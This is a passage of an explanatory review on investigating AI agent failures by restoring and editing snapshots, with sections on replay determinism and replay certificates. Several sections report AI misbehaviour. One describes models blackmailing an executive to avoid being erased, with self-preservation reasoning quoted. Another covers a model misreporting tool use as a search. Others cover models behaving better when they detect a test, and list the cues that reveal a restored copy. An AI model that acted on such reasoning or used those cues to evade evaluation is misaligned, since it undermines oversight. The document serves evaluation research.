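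Canale and Soulis also had five models supervise live runs. GPT-6.1 Sol was the worst of the five at preventing failures, though it was one of the better models at diagnosing them afterwards.

### A repair need not be the cause

Suppose the shop restores the refund agent to the moment of its decision and forces it to refuse. None of these copies pays, so if 15 of 20 placebo continuations do, the repair scores 75 points. But forcing a refusal would work just as well whether the agent had paid because of the note, the promise or chance. The repair shows where the shop could have stopped the refund, but not why the agent paid.

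Canale and Soulis make the same distinction. In their example, an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Making the agent read the policy or correcting the amount would each count as a repair under the score. The run with the missing e-mail also had more than one repair. Two models had the agent look up an order nine steps before the e-mail, and it then succeeded in 3 of 5 continuations and none of the placebos, again a difference of 60 points. Ma and colleagues also found that several different changes could each rescue the same run.

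Whether a repair works depends on the step and, as *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) finds, on which model continues afterwards. For example, making an agent read the policy helps only if the agent then applies it. An agent may also recover from an error without any help. In *When Failures Propagate* (2026), agents searched for documents in several rounds, and a later search sometimes found clean evidence that made up for a corrupted earlier result. The corrupted result was a genuine fault, but it caused only some copies to fail.

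A step can also be a cause of a failure even when repairing it doesn't prevent the failure. If the note and the promise were each enough to make the agent pay, it would still pay after only one was removed, and an investigator who tested them separately would wrongly conclude that neither caused the payment. Canale and Soulis suspect that some failures combine several independent mistakes, which a single action can't fix.

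For people who want better agents, the difference between a cause and a repair may not matter much. *CausalFlow* (2026) looks for the smallest change that makes a failed run succeed and saves the two versions as a pair that a model can later learn from. The shop might also be content with a repair, such as requiring staff to confirm any promised refund. But if the agent paid because of the note, that note is still in the memory store, and the agent may read it before making decisions the new rule doesn't cover, such as whether to offer a discount or a replacement.

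## Changing what a copy remembers or is told to test why it acted, 2025 to 2026

To find out whether the refund agent paid because of the note, the shop has to change what the copy has read, then let it decide whether to pay. Deleting the note removes the advice, but it also shortens the context and removes a sign that the agent has handled such cases before. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish four kinds of edit that can help separate these effects. All four leave the environment and the running programs as they were at the snapshot.

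| Edit | What the investigator does | Example from the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Corrects errors in the history | The note now says that small refunds follow the usual rules |
| Change of speaker | Attributes the same words to someone else | The advice about ratings comes from the customer |
| Neutral history | Substitutes other text of the same length | The note is about parcel sizes |
| Insertion | Adds an error or a summary that wasn't there | A copy from a case in which the agent refused receives the note |

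### Repairing past errors

Language models get worse at long tasks even when every step is easy. The cause might be the growing context or the mistakes that accumulate in it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated these two possible causes by rewriting the models' earlier answers. In each turn of the task, the model received a word, looked up its number in a list and added that number to a running total. An answer counted as correct if the addition was right, even if the previous total was wrong.

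The researchers filled the history with invented answers, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history was fully correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect, so length alone had little effect on their accuracy. As the share of wrong answers rose, the same models made more mistakes of their own.

Qwen3 models that reason before they answer didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training may have taught these models to aim for the right answer instead of continuing a pattern, or that removing their earlier reasoning from the context may have helped. Many agents now run on reasoning models, so old mistakes may mislead them less than these figures suggest, but a result from adding numbers may not carry over to tasks like judging a refund request.

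### Giving the same words to another speaker

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, planted a wrong statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other versions, they also repeated the statement word for word, labeled as a user's message, a tool result or an entry in the model's memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and type of task, at least one of these labels significantly increased how often the model pointed out the error. The most effective label raised that rate by 23 to 93 percentage points. Each combination had only 30 tasks, all chosen because the model had previously let the error pass.

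Repeating a statement also draws attention to it, so the researchers tried several controls on one model, Qwen2.5-72B. The model pointed out the error in 16.7% of cases when the statement appeared only in its reasoning. Adding a second copy of the statement between meaningless tags raised this to 40%, and labelling that copy as memory raised it to 70%, so more than half of the gain came from the label.

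But the final answers hardly improved. The model had often already worked out the right number without mentioning the wrong one, so the label mostly changed what it wrote about the error. In the refund case, the shop should count how many copies pay the refund rather than how many criticise the note.

In a separate test, Chen and colleagues used problems the model had solved correctly. The model adopted a wrong claim planted in its own reasoning 83% of the time, but the same claim from a user, a tool or its memory at most 3.3% of the time. Adding one sentence that told the model to treat the memory as true without checking raised the rate for memory from 3.3% to 70%. If the shop's instructions contain a similar sentence about the agent's notes, that sentence may have contributed as much to the refund as the note did, so the shop should test copies without that sentence.

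### Substituting a history of the same length

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents play games in which a player gains by cheating once but everyone does better by cooperating over time. Letting the agents see more of the past rounds reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. To test whether the length of the history caused the drop, the researchers kept 80 rounds in view in one game but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds in which both players cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that it rose from 6.9% to 97.4% in one of them.

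So the length can't have been the main problem. But the invented rounds gave the agents a good reason to cooperate. Measuring the effect of the real rounds would require filler that favours neither choice, like the note about parcel sizes.

Written reasoning protected the Qwen3 models in the adding task, but it often reduced cooperation in these games. When Llama-3.3-70B could see 80 past rounds of one game, it cooperated every time if it gave only its decision, and 6.9% of the time if it reasoned first. Liu and colleagues think the reasoning let the models list past betrayals. An investigator who turns off an agent's reasoning to save money may therefore get different results from the same edits.

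### Direct and total effects

In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a chat assistant with a memory store a wrong answer in the third of 15 turns and followed its effects through the conversation. The error could reach later turns through the memory, or through the conversation if a simulated user built the next question on the wrong answer. Shortly after the error, the researchers repaired the conversation, the memory or both, then asked the assistant directly about the disputed point in later turns. The table shows how much more often it gave the wrong answer than in conversations that never contained the error.

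| Repaired | Extra wrong answers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.8 points | |
| Conversation only | 12.9 points | 27.5% |
| Memory only | 5.3 points | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.3 points | 98.3% |

The error explained nearly all of the later mistakes, mostly through its effect on the memory. Someone who repaired only the conversation would leave the memory unchanged and might conclude that the error explained about a quarter of the mistakes. The assistant was a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the researchers kept only conversations in which the error had reached the memory, so the proportions may well differ for other agents.

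A direct effect is the effect of changing one component while everything else stays the same, including any damage an earlier error has done. The total effect also includes whatever that error changed along the way. Editing an agent's history at a snapshot measures a direct effect, given the state of the world at that moment.

Suppose that the agent sent the customer a discount code after paying the refund, and the owner suspects that paying the refund led it to send the code. She forks the agent just after the refund and edits the context so that the agent appears to have refused. The order database still lists the kettle as refunded, so a copy that looks up the order finds a refund that, according to its own history, it turned down. An agent that had really refused would not normally see this mismatch, so if the copy withholds the code, it may be reacting to the contradiction. Pakhomov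 and Nijkamp call such a combination of context and database "off-support".

The owner can avoid it by forking the agent before the refund, making the copy refuse, and letting the copy continue. This measures the total effect. She can also edit the history and the database together. The database may matter more than the history. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite *ChainSWE*, a 2026 test in which coding agents fix several bugs in the same software one after another. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each stage began with correctly repaired code, and 36.5% when they built on their own earlier work.

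Li and colleagues largely avoid the problem because they compare only the model's next action with and without an edit, which leaves the copy no time to find a contradiction. This measures the direct effect on one decision, which is enough if the shop wants to know whether the note's wording swayed the agent. To learn what would have happened if nobody had ever stored the note, the shop needs the total effect.

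### Testing a stated motive

An agent that misbehaves sometimes writes down a reason, and investigators want to know whether it is the real one. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a blackmail scenario that Anthropic researchers had invented. An AI assistant called Alex reads a company's e-mails and learns that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is going to erase Alex at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him, and their reasoning includes sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations".

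The researchers took 20 runs that ended in blackmail from each of four open-weight models. They cut the reasoning just before a given sentence, had the model continue 100 times from there, and compared the endings. A deleted idea often reappeared a few sentences later, so they repeated the cut and continuation until it no longer did.

Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, usually within one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed how the runs ended. Sentences that set out a plan had more influence. Macar and colleagues conclude that the sentences about self-preservation look more like a justification for the agent's actions than a cause of them.

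They call this a null result because a model may have goals that it doesn't write down. Removing the sentence about survival also left the e-mail about erasing Alex in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that the models would have blackmailed Johnson without that threat. Testing this would require editing the e-mail.

Macar and colleagues also inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns, but the models blackmailed Johnson about as often as before. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases stopped the blackmail altogether. The handwritten sentences often read as out of place, and the models tended to ignore them. A handwritten edit that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that its content doesn't matter. Instead of rewriting the refund note by hand, the shop could have the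 agent write up the earlier case several times and pick a version that doesn't praise refunds.

In another of their experiments, a hint kept influencing a model's answers after it was removed. They gave the model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. They then moved the opening sentences of its reasoning, which never mentioned the hint, into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The more sentences they moved, the more often it chose the wrong answer. Similarly, if the refund agent had already written some reasoning after reading the note, deleting only the note would leave part of its influence. To remove that influence, the shop would need to delete the reasoning too, or fork the agent as soon as the note arrives.

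These experiments only had to restore text (the prompt and part of the reasoning), because the company existed only in the prompt and the model sent no real e-mails. They also required models that can continue from the middle of their own reasoning, which a hosting provider may not allow.

### Rerunning real conversations with a new model

OpenAI restarts real conversations to predict how often a new model will misbehave once people use it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They cut each conversation at a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the rate of one kind of misbehaviour later rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the reruns had predicted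 the direction correctly 84% of the time.

The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. From the reruns, the researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the source of such errors, they also reran GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.4 itself as a control. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the rerun setup and the live service, and much less from using an older model's conversations.

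Reruns of this kind restore the conversation but not everything the tools depend on. For coding agents that would leave out too much, so the researchers developed a fuller method using about 120,000 runs by OpenAI staff. They restored the code to its state at the time, including files not yet committed to version control. A second language model simulated the tools' replies. It could run commands on the restored code, consult the original run, look up similar tool calls from other runs, and read from network services without changing anything.

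A third model then saw a real ending and a simulated one and was asked to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulation 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is about the rate expected from guessing. Williams and colleagues note that the original run helps less when the new model takes a very different path. This is a bigger limitation when looking for causes, because an edit that changes what the copy does sends it down a path the original never took.

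Replacing the model also tests something different from editing the history. If the shop gives its snapshot to a newer model and the copies refuse the refund, the shop learns that an upgrade might prevent such refunds, but not why the old model paid.

### Signs that give a copy away

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. In Anthropic's original 2025 study of the blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This doesn't prove that the suspicion prevented the blackmail, because the runs weren't randomly assigned and a model that was going to decline anyway may have been more inclined to mention a test.

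Real conversations contain fewer signs of being a test than invented ones. Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 judge whether complete conversations were tests. It labeled as tests 5.38% of real conversations, 5.12% of reruns, and 98.9% to 100% of the runs in six groups of traditional tests. It relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mislabeled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

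A restored agent has more ways to notice that it is being tested than a chatbot writing one reply. The refund agent's context may be dated March while the payment provider's responses are dated June. Its login may have expired, so that every tool fails. An imitation payment provider may issue receipts with an obviously made-up number, such as 12345. The edit itself can also reveal the test, for instance if the shop deletes the note but leaves a later message that mentions it. A recovery note like AgentRewind's would immediately reveal that the agent is a restored copy, unless the investigator turned the note off.

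If such signs make every copy cautious, the unchanged copies may refuse the refund too, and the note will appear harmless. The shop could check for this by asking a separate model to pick out the restored runs from a mixture of live and restored ones. Asking the copies themselves would put the idea of a test into their context. The shop could also measure the effect of a sign directly by running some unchanged copies with a working login and others with an expired one.

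### How many copies an experiment needs

Suppose 40% of the unchanged copies would pay in the long run, and 20% of those without the note. With only a few copies of each kind, chance could easily hide this difference. The usual estimate of the number needed, which follows from the formula that Pakhomov and Nijkamp use for planning, is

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

*n* is the number of copies of each kind, *p* is the average of the two rates and *d* is the difference between them. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With *p* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.2, *n* is about 82.

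| Rates to tell apart | Copies of each kind |
|---|---|
| 20% and 60% | 24 |
| 20% and 40% | 82 |
| 20% and 30% | 294 |
| 20% and 25% | 1,094 |

Twenty copies in each group are enough to detect the note's effect if it changes the share of copies that pay from 75% to 10%, but subtler effects require more. Testing all four edits against an unchanged group, with 82 copies in each group, would take 410 copies, and each additional comparison raises the chance of a false alarm.

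All these copies would come from one snapshot, so they could explain only this refund. To learn whether such notes generally lead the agent to pay, the shop would need snapshots from many cases. Copies from the same case tend to behave alike, so they provide less information than the same number from different cases. Pakhomov and Nijkamp account for this in an experiment they have designed but not run. It would use 288 snapshots from 144 tasks and run three copies of each snapshot for each version of the history, or 864 per version. They count those 864 copies as only 400 to 550 independent ones, enough to detect a difference of 8 to 10 points.

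### Altering a system under investigation

An investigator who edits the live agent instead of a copy can destroy the evidence. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report and investigate serious incidents, including deaths and serious damage to property. Under paragraph 6, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

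A refund agent is probably not a high-risk system, and $30 is not a serious incident. But if an agent that screened job applicants had illegally rejected people because of a stored note, deleting that note from the live memory store could breach the rule. Keeping an untouched snapshot and editing only copies seems to comply. The rule doesn't mention copies, though, so a cautious provider would inform the authorities first. Taking the snapshot early would help, because an agent that stays in service may overwrite its own notes.

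The Act as adopted in 2024 made Article 73 apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The delay would cover the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Article 73 depends on that definition, so wherever the delay takes effect, it would also postpone the duty not to alter the system.

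## Checking that a restored copy behaves like the original, November 2026

An untouched snapshot is useful evidence only if copies restored from it behave as the original agent did. A copy can be faithful in at least three senses. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that investigators should say which kind of faithfulness they need and then measure it.

| What stays the same | How to check it | A question that needs it |
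|---|---|---|
| The stored state | Compare hashes of the saved and restored data | Did the restore damage the context or the files? |
| Every later step | Compare each call and result with the original run | Would this particular run have paid without the note? |
| How often each outcome occurs | Run many copies and compare the rates | Does the note make the agent more likely to pay? |

Matching hashes show only that the restored data equals the saved data. If the snapshot left something out, the hashes still match. Two groups of runs can have the same rates without matching step by step, just as two fair dice rarely produce the same sequence of rolls.

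Most experiments on copies need only the rates at which the copies take an action. Exact replay matters when someone asks about a single run. Suppose 40 of 100 unchanged copies pay the refund, and 20 of 100 copies without the note do. The original agent paid, and its owner wants to know whether it would have refused without the note. If the rates are exact, at most 20 of the 40 paying runs would still have paid, so at least half would have refused, and possibly all. For a definite answer, the owner would have to repeat the original run with the same random choices and only the note removed.

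### Why a model can answer the same input differently

Exact replay requires the model to produce the same output from the same input, which rounding often prevents even at temperature zero. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 each time, and the total is 100. If it adds the first two numbers and the last two separately, it gets 100 and 0.8, and their sum of 100.8 rounds to 101.

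Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, explain why a server changes the order in which it adds numbers. When a graphics chip handles a single request, most of its many processors would otherwise be idle, so the software splits a sum of four numbers between two processors and combines the results. With four requests, there is enough work to keep the processors busy without splitting sums, so each processor adds up whole sums from left to right. The refund agent's request might therefore produce 101 when the server is quiet and 100 when it is busy.

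The same request can get different replies because the server processes it in a batch with other requests, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. Many engineers had blamed processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but in September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that this is mostly wrong. A chip can multiply the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times and get the same result every time, because the software for running language models hardly ever adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) confirmed this for two common programs on NVIDIA chips. A provider that had recorded the whole batch could in principle reproduce an old reply exactly, but a customer never sees the other requests.

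Thinking Machines Lab sent an open model, Qwen3-235B, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers kept diverging because a model continues from what it has already written. In an agent, the token that changes might be part of a tool's name or an amount of money.

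A change in server load can have a small effect on a model's final answers. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on SGLang, a program for running language models, and the model's answers changed on 33 of 1,319 school maths problems. But an agent makes many decisions in a row, so it has more chances to diverge.

A restored copy can also differ from the original because the original agent's model wrote its replies one token at a time, while a copy on another server reads the same text all at once, which groups the sums differently. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) had a small Llama model write a response, gave the same text to a separate server, and compared the model's scores for each possible next token. With the standard settings of vLLM, another widely used program, only 53 of 384 sets of scores matched exactly. Most of these differences are probably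 too small to change the next word, but they mean that processing a saved conversation again reproduces the model's intermediate calculations only approximately.

### What identical answers cost

The simplest remedy is to run the model on one's own computer and give it one request at a time, so that the batch never changes. Shah found that a local model run this way replayed exactly when the seed was fixed. A seed is a number that determines all of a program's random choices, so the temperature needn't be zero. This method works for a small experiment but is far too slow for a server with many users.

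Batch-invariant computation lets the server keep batching requests by fixing the order of every sum, whatever else the chip is doing. When Thinking Machines Lab tried it, all 1,000 answers about Feynman came out identical. It is slower because the chip can no longer use the fastest method for each batch. A job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 in the lab's first version and 42 after some improvements.

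Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described how SGLang had adopted the method, and vLLM has since added it too. The method remained slow. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a batch of 11 requests in which only one needed a repeatable answer, but the whole batch had to use the slower method, and total output fell by 56%. The paper suggests that this is why, in January 2026, people were using the method mainly for debugging and verification.

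Researchers have since found faster methods. Zhao and colleagues let the order of the sums depend on the batch size but keep that size constant by filling empty places with dummy requests. They process each new prompt alone. A step that normally took 19.4 milliseconds took 88.4 with batch-invariant computation and 32.6 with their method. *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8% extra delay with specially written software. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes batch-invariant computation throughout training and use, and calls its overhead during text generation negligible.

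In the newest figures, from November 2026, Xin and colleagues found that the repeatable modes built into vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Their system, Detent, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. It keeps most of the fast methods but stops the server from choosing between them based on the batch.

The built-in modes also don't always work. Qin and colleagues found that vLLM's mode passed every test with the Llama model, but with Google's Gemma 3 4B, the modes in both vLLM and SGLang gave mismatched scores in every kind of test. Their own server, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they verified its design with machine-checked proofs. Vosti is slower than the standard settings of vLLM and SGLang, and so far runs on only one chip at a time. Its guarantee holds only while the model, software and hardware stay the same,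 so someone who wants to replay a decision from last month needs the old software and the same type of chip.

According to *Batch Invariance*, vLLM's batch-invariant mode is still in beta, and developers have to switch it on. Much of the demand for such tools comes from reinforcement learning, which can break down if the training program calculates slightly different probabilities from the program that generates the model's attempts. An investigator could use the same tools. With Detent and a saved seed, models with up to 70 billion parameters repeated their attempts bit for bit, even when the batches differed.

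### What a hosted model allows

The shop can use any of this only if it runs the model itself or its provider offers it. OpenAI has let customers set a seed but promises only a best effort. It says replies will mostly be identical if the seed, the settings and the system fingerprint all match. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, warns that some variation is not uncommon even then, and that longer replies vary more. A user on OpenAI's forum reports, in the thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, that OpenAI has marked the seed as deprecated and left it out of the newer Responses interface. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 reject any request that changes the temperature from its default, so customers can't ask for the most probable token each time.

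Pakhomov and Nijkamp tried an exact replay of customer-service tasks through a hosting company, using a temperature of 1.0 and a fixed seed. They regenerated 56 calls, but in 52 of them the agent had already left its original path, so the input was different. The other four had byte-for-byte identical inputs, but none of the replies matched the originals. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched, as did two complete runs.

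Four calls are very few, and the hosting company may have ignored the seed. In that case the replies would differ at this temperature even if the model's calculations were perfectly repeatable. The test is a reason to measure repeatability on the service one uses, but it doesn't show how often hosted models fail to repeat their replies.

### Copies that agreed with one another but not with the original

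To study sources of chance in a run other than the model, Pakhomov and Nijkamp replaced the model with a fixed script that knew the right answers. They used AgentCE-Bench, a simulated environment in which an agent fills gaps in a grid by calling tools, and wrote their own snapshot software for that environment. The tools could fail at random, and the script then tried again, up to ten times per gap. The main experiment covered 24 states, taken a third or two thirds of the way through tasks from six subject areas with few or many gaps.

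With the random failures switched off, the researchers restored five copies of each of 108 states, and the hashes always matched. They also tested the hash check by changing a single detail in some snapshots, and it caught all 45 changes.

Then they made each tool call fail with a probability of 5% or 20%. Five copies of the same snapshot now behaved differently from one another in 17 of the 24 states at the 5% rate and in 22 at the 20% rate, although their starting hashes were still identical.

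The cause was the random numbers. A program usually gets these from a formula that produces a long, fixed list. The seed selects the list, and the program takes the next number whenever it needs one. Here these numbers determined whether the tools failed, but the snapshot didn't record how far down the list the program had got.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a fixed seed for each state. The table shows how many of the 24 states had runs that differed.

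| Runs compared | 5% failures | 20% failures |
|---|---|---|
| Two uninterrupted runs | 0 | 0 |
| Five restored copies with one another | 0 | 0 |
| Restored copy with the live run | 9 | 20 |
| State rebuilt by repeating all earlier calls, with the live run | 0 | 0 |
| Restored copy with its place in the list, with the live run | 0 | 0 |

The live run had already used some of the numbers before the snapshot, but every restored copy started again at the top of the list. If the live run had used 12 numbers, its next call depended on the thirteenth, while each copy's next call depended on the first. The copies therefore had the same tool failures as one another, but different ones from the live run.

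Even the agreement in 15 states at the lower failure rate was mostly luck. The live runs made about seven further calls on average. At a 5% failure rate, seven calls have a 70% chance of all succeeding, so two unrelated runs would both avoid failures, and look identical, about half the time. The researchers calculated that unrelated random numbers would have produced differences in 45% of the states at the lower failure rate, compared with the 38% observed, and in 84% at the higher rate, compared with 83% observed.

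Once the snapshot also stored the program's place in its list of random numbers, every difference disappeared. Starting with the same seed and repeating all the earlier calls worked too, because the repeated calls used up the same numbers.

Restoring several copies of a snapshot and checking whether they agree would not have revealed the fault in any of the 24 states, because every copy had it. Finding it requires a run that didn't start from the snapshot.

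The final scores didn't reveal the problem either. They were the same in every comparison because the script simply retried failed calls. Even at the 20% failure rate, the chance of ten failures in a row is about one in ten million.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp say they added the comparison among seeded copies, and the separate seed for each state, after seeing some of the results. These additions don't seem to have exaggerated the problem, because with the single seed that the environment normally uses, the restored copies differed from the live run in 18 and 24 states.

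### A restore that did nothing

The researchers had a different problem with AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They restored an earlier state by copying the old database files back into place, but the program kept using the databases it already had open in memory. No error message appeared, and they noticed only because they compared hashes after the restore. When they cleared the databases from memory first, all 25 restored copies, five for each of five tasks, gave identical results. They didn't test AppWorld's own functions for saving and loading.

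The hash check missed the random numbers because the snapshot never contained them, but it caught the restore that the program ignored. To catch that, the check has to hash the data the running program uses, because the files on disk would have looked correct.

The same could easily happen to the shop. If it restores the order file from just before the refund, the database server may keep answering from memory, where the kettle is already marked as refunded. Comparing the copies with one another wouldn't reveal this.

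### The replay certificate

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who explains an agent's behaviour by editing its history should also report a replay certificate, a measured rate at which restored copies agree with a reference run. For the shop, this would mean the following:

1. Decide in advance whether the question needs exact replay or only matching rates, and how much agreement is enough.
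2. Choose a probe, meaning what will drive the copies after the restore, such as a fixed script or the agent itself.
3. Restore copies with nothing changed, and compare them with a run that didn't start from the snapshot.
4. For exact replay, give both the same random numbers and compare every step. For rates, run many of each and compare one measure, such as the share that pay.
5. Plant small changes in some copies to make sure that the comparison would notice them.
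6. Report every attempted restore, including any that crashed.

No such rate is reported for any of the earlier methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed. Most research on agent failures doesn't need one, because it doesn't restore a working state partway through a run and continue the same agent from there. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two AI coders classify 41 papers on the subject from summaries. One coder found only one paper that did this, and the other found three.

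A certificate is valid only for its probe. If the shop's script only looks up orders, it can't detect that the copy's login for sending e-mails has expired. The certificate also can't prove that the snapshot left nothing out. Restoring the place in the list made all 24 states agree for one script, and the researchers say this doesn't show that the stored state is complete. Zero differences in 24 random trials would be compatible with a true difference rate of up to 14%, and these 24 states weren't a random sample.

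It is also unknown how much such faults matter when a model is in charge, because the experiment used a script instead of a model. The script always retried a failed call. A model might also retry, switch to another tool, or tell the customer that the system is down.

It is hard to show that restored copies pay refunds at the same rate as the live agent. The refund agent continued from the snapshot only once, so the shop has one live outcome to compare with its copies. It could combine many cases and check whether the copies pay as often as the live agent did across all of them. But in planning a larger experiment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp estimate that showing two rates to be within 5 percentage points of each other would take about 1,500 independent pairs of runs, and few shops have that many disputed refunds.

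### Whether many reruns are enough

Shah sets a looser standard, relying on many copies and confidence intervals because hosted models don't give the same output every time. This makes sense for questions about rates, where it doesn't matter which random numbers a copy gets as long as each copy gets its own. In the 24-state experiment, the unseeded copies differed from the live run, but their tools were just as likely to fail.

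Giving all the copies the same seed can even make the check less informative. Suppose the memory service picks at random between two equally relevant notes, and the original agent got the one with praise for small refunds. If 20 copies restart with the same seed, all 20 might get the other note, and the shop would have observed only one random pick by the memory service.

The shop could run copies in pairs, one with the note and one without it, using the same random numbers within each pair and new numbers for the next. A tool failure would then tend to affect both copies in a pair, making the note's effect easier to detect. If the outcomes within each pair had a correlation of 0.5, about 40 pairs would be enough to tell payment rates of 40% and 20% apart, instead of 82 independent copies of each kind.

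This works better for tools than for models. Once the two copies have written different words, the same random number no longer selects the same next word. Shah leaves the technique for later work. The tools' numbers can also stop matching, because a copy that makes one extra call uses one extra number. Linking each number to a particular call, such as the second lookup of the kettle order, would reduce this problem.

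More reruns reduce the effect of chance, but they can't correct a bad restore. If the restore didn't reset the order database, 1,000 copies, changed or unchanged, would only give a very precise answer about the wrong situation. The crash test on Terminal-Bench showed that incomplete restores can also affect a real model a great deal.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore seem right that investigators should compare their copies with something outside the snapshot. They accept matching rates where the question allows it, so their disagreement with Shah is fairly narrow. The shop doesn't need a bit-for-bit replay to find out whether the note makes refunds more likely. But it should at least compare the first tool results its unchanged copies receive with those in the original log, including the order's status, the notes and the payment history.

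The owner should also be suspicious if only one of 20 unchanged copies pays the refund. The original refund may have been a rare accident, or the snapshot may have lost whatever caused it, and the owner can't find out which by running more copies from the same snapshot.
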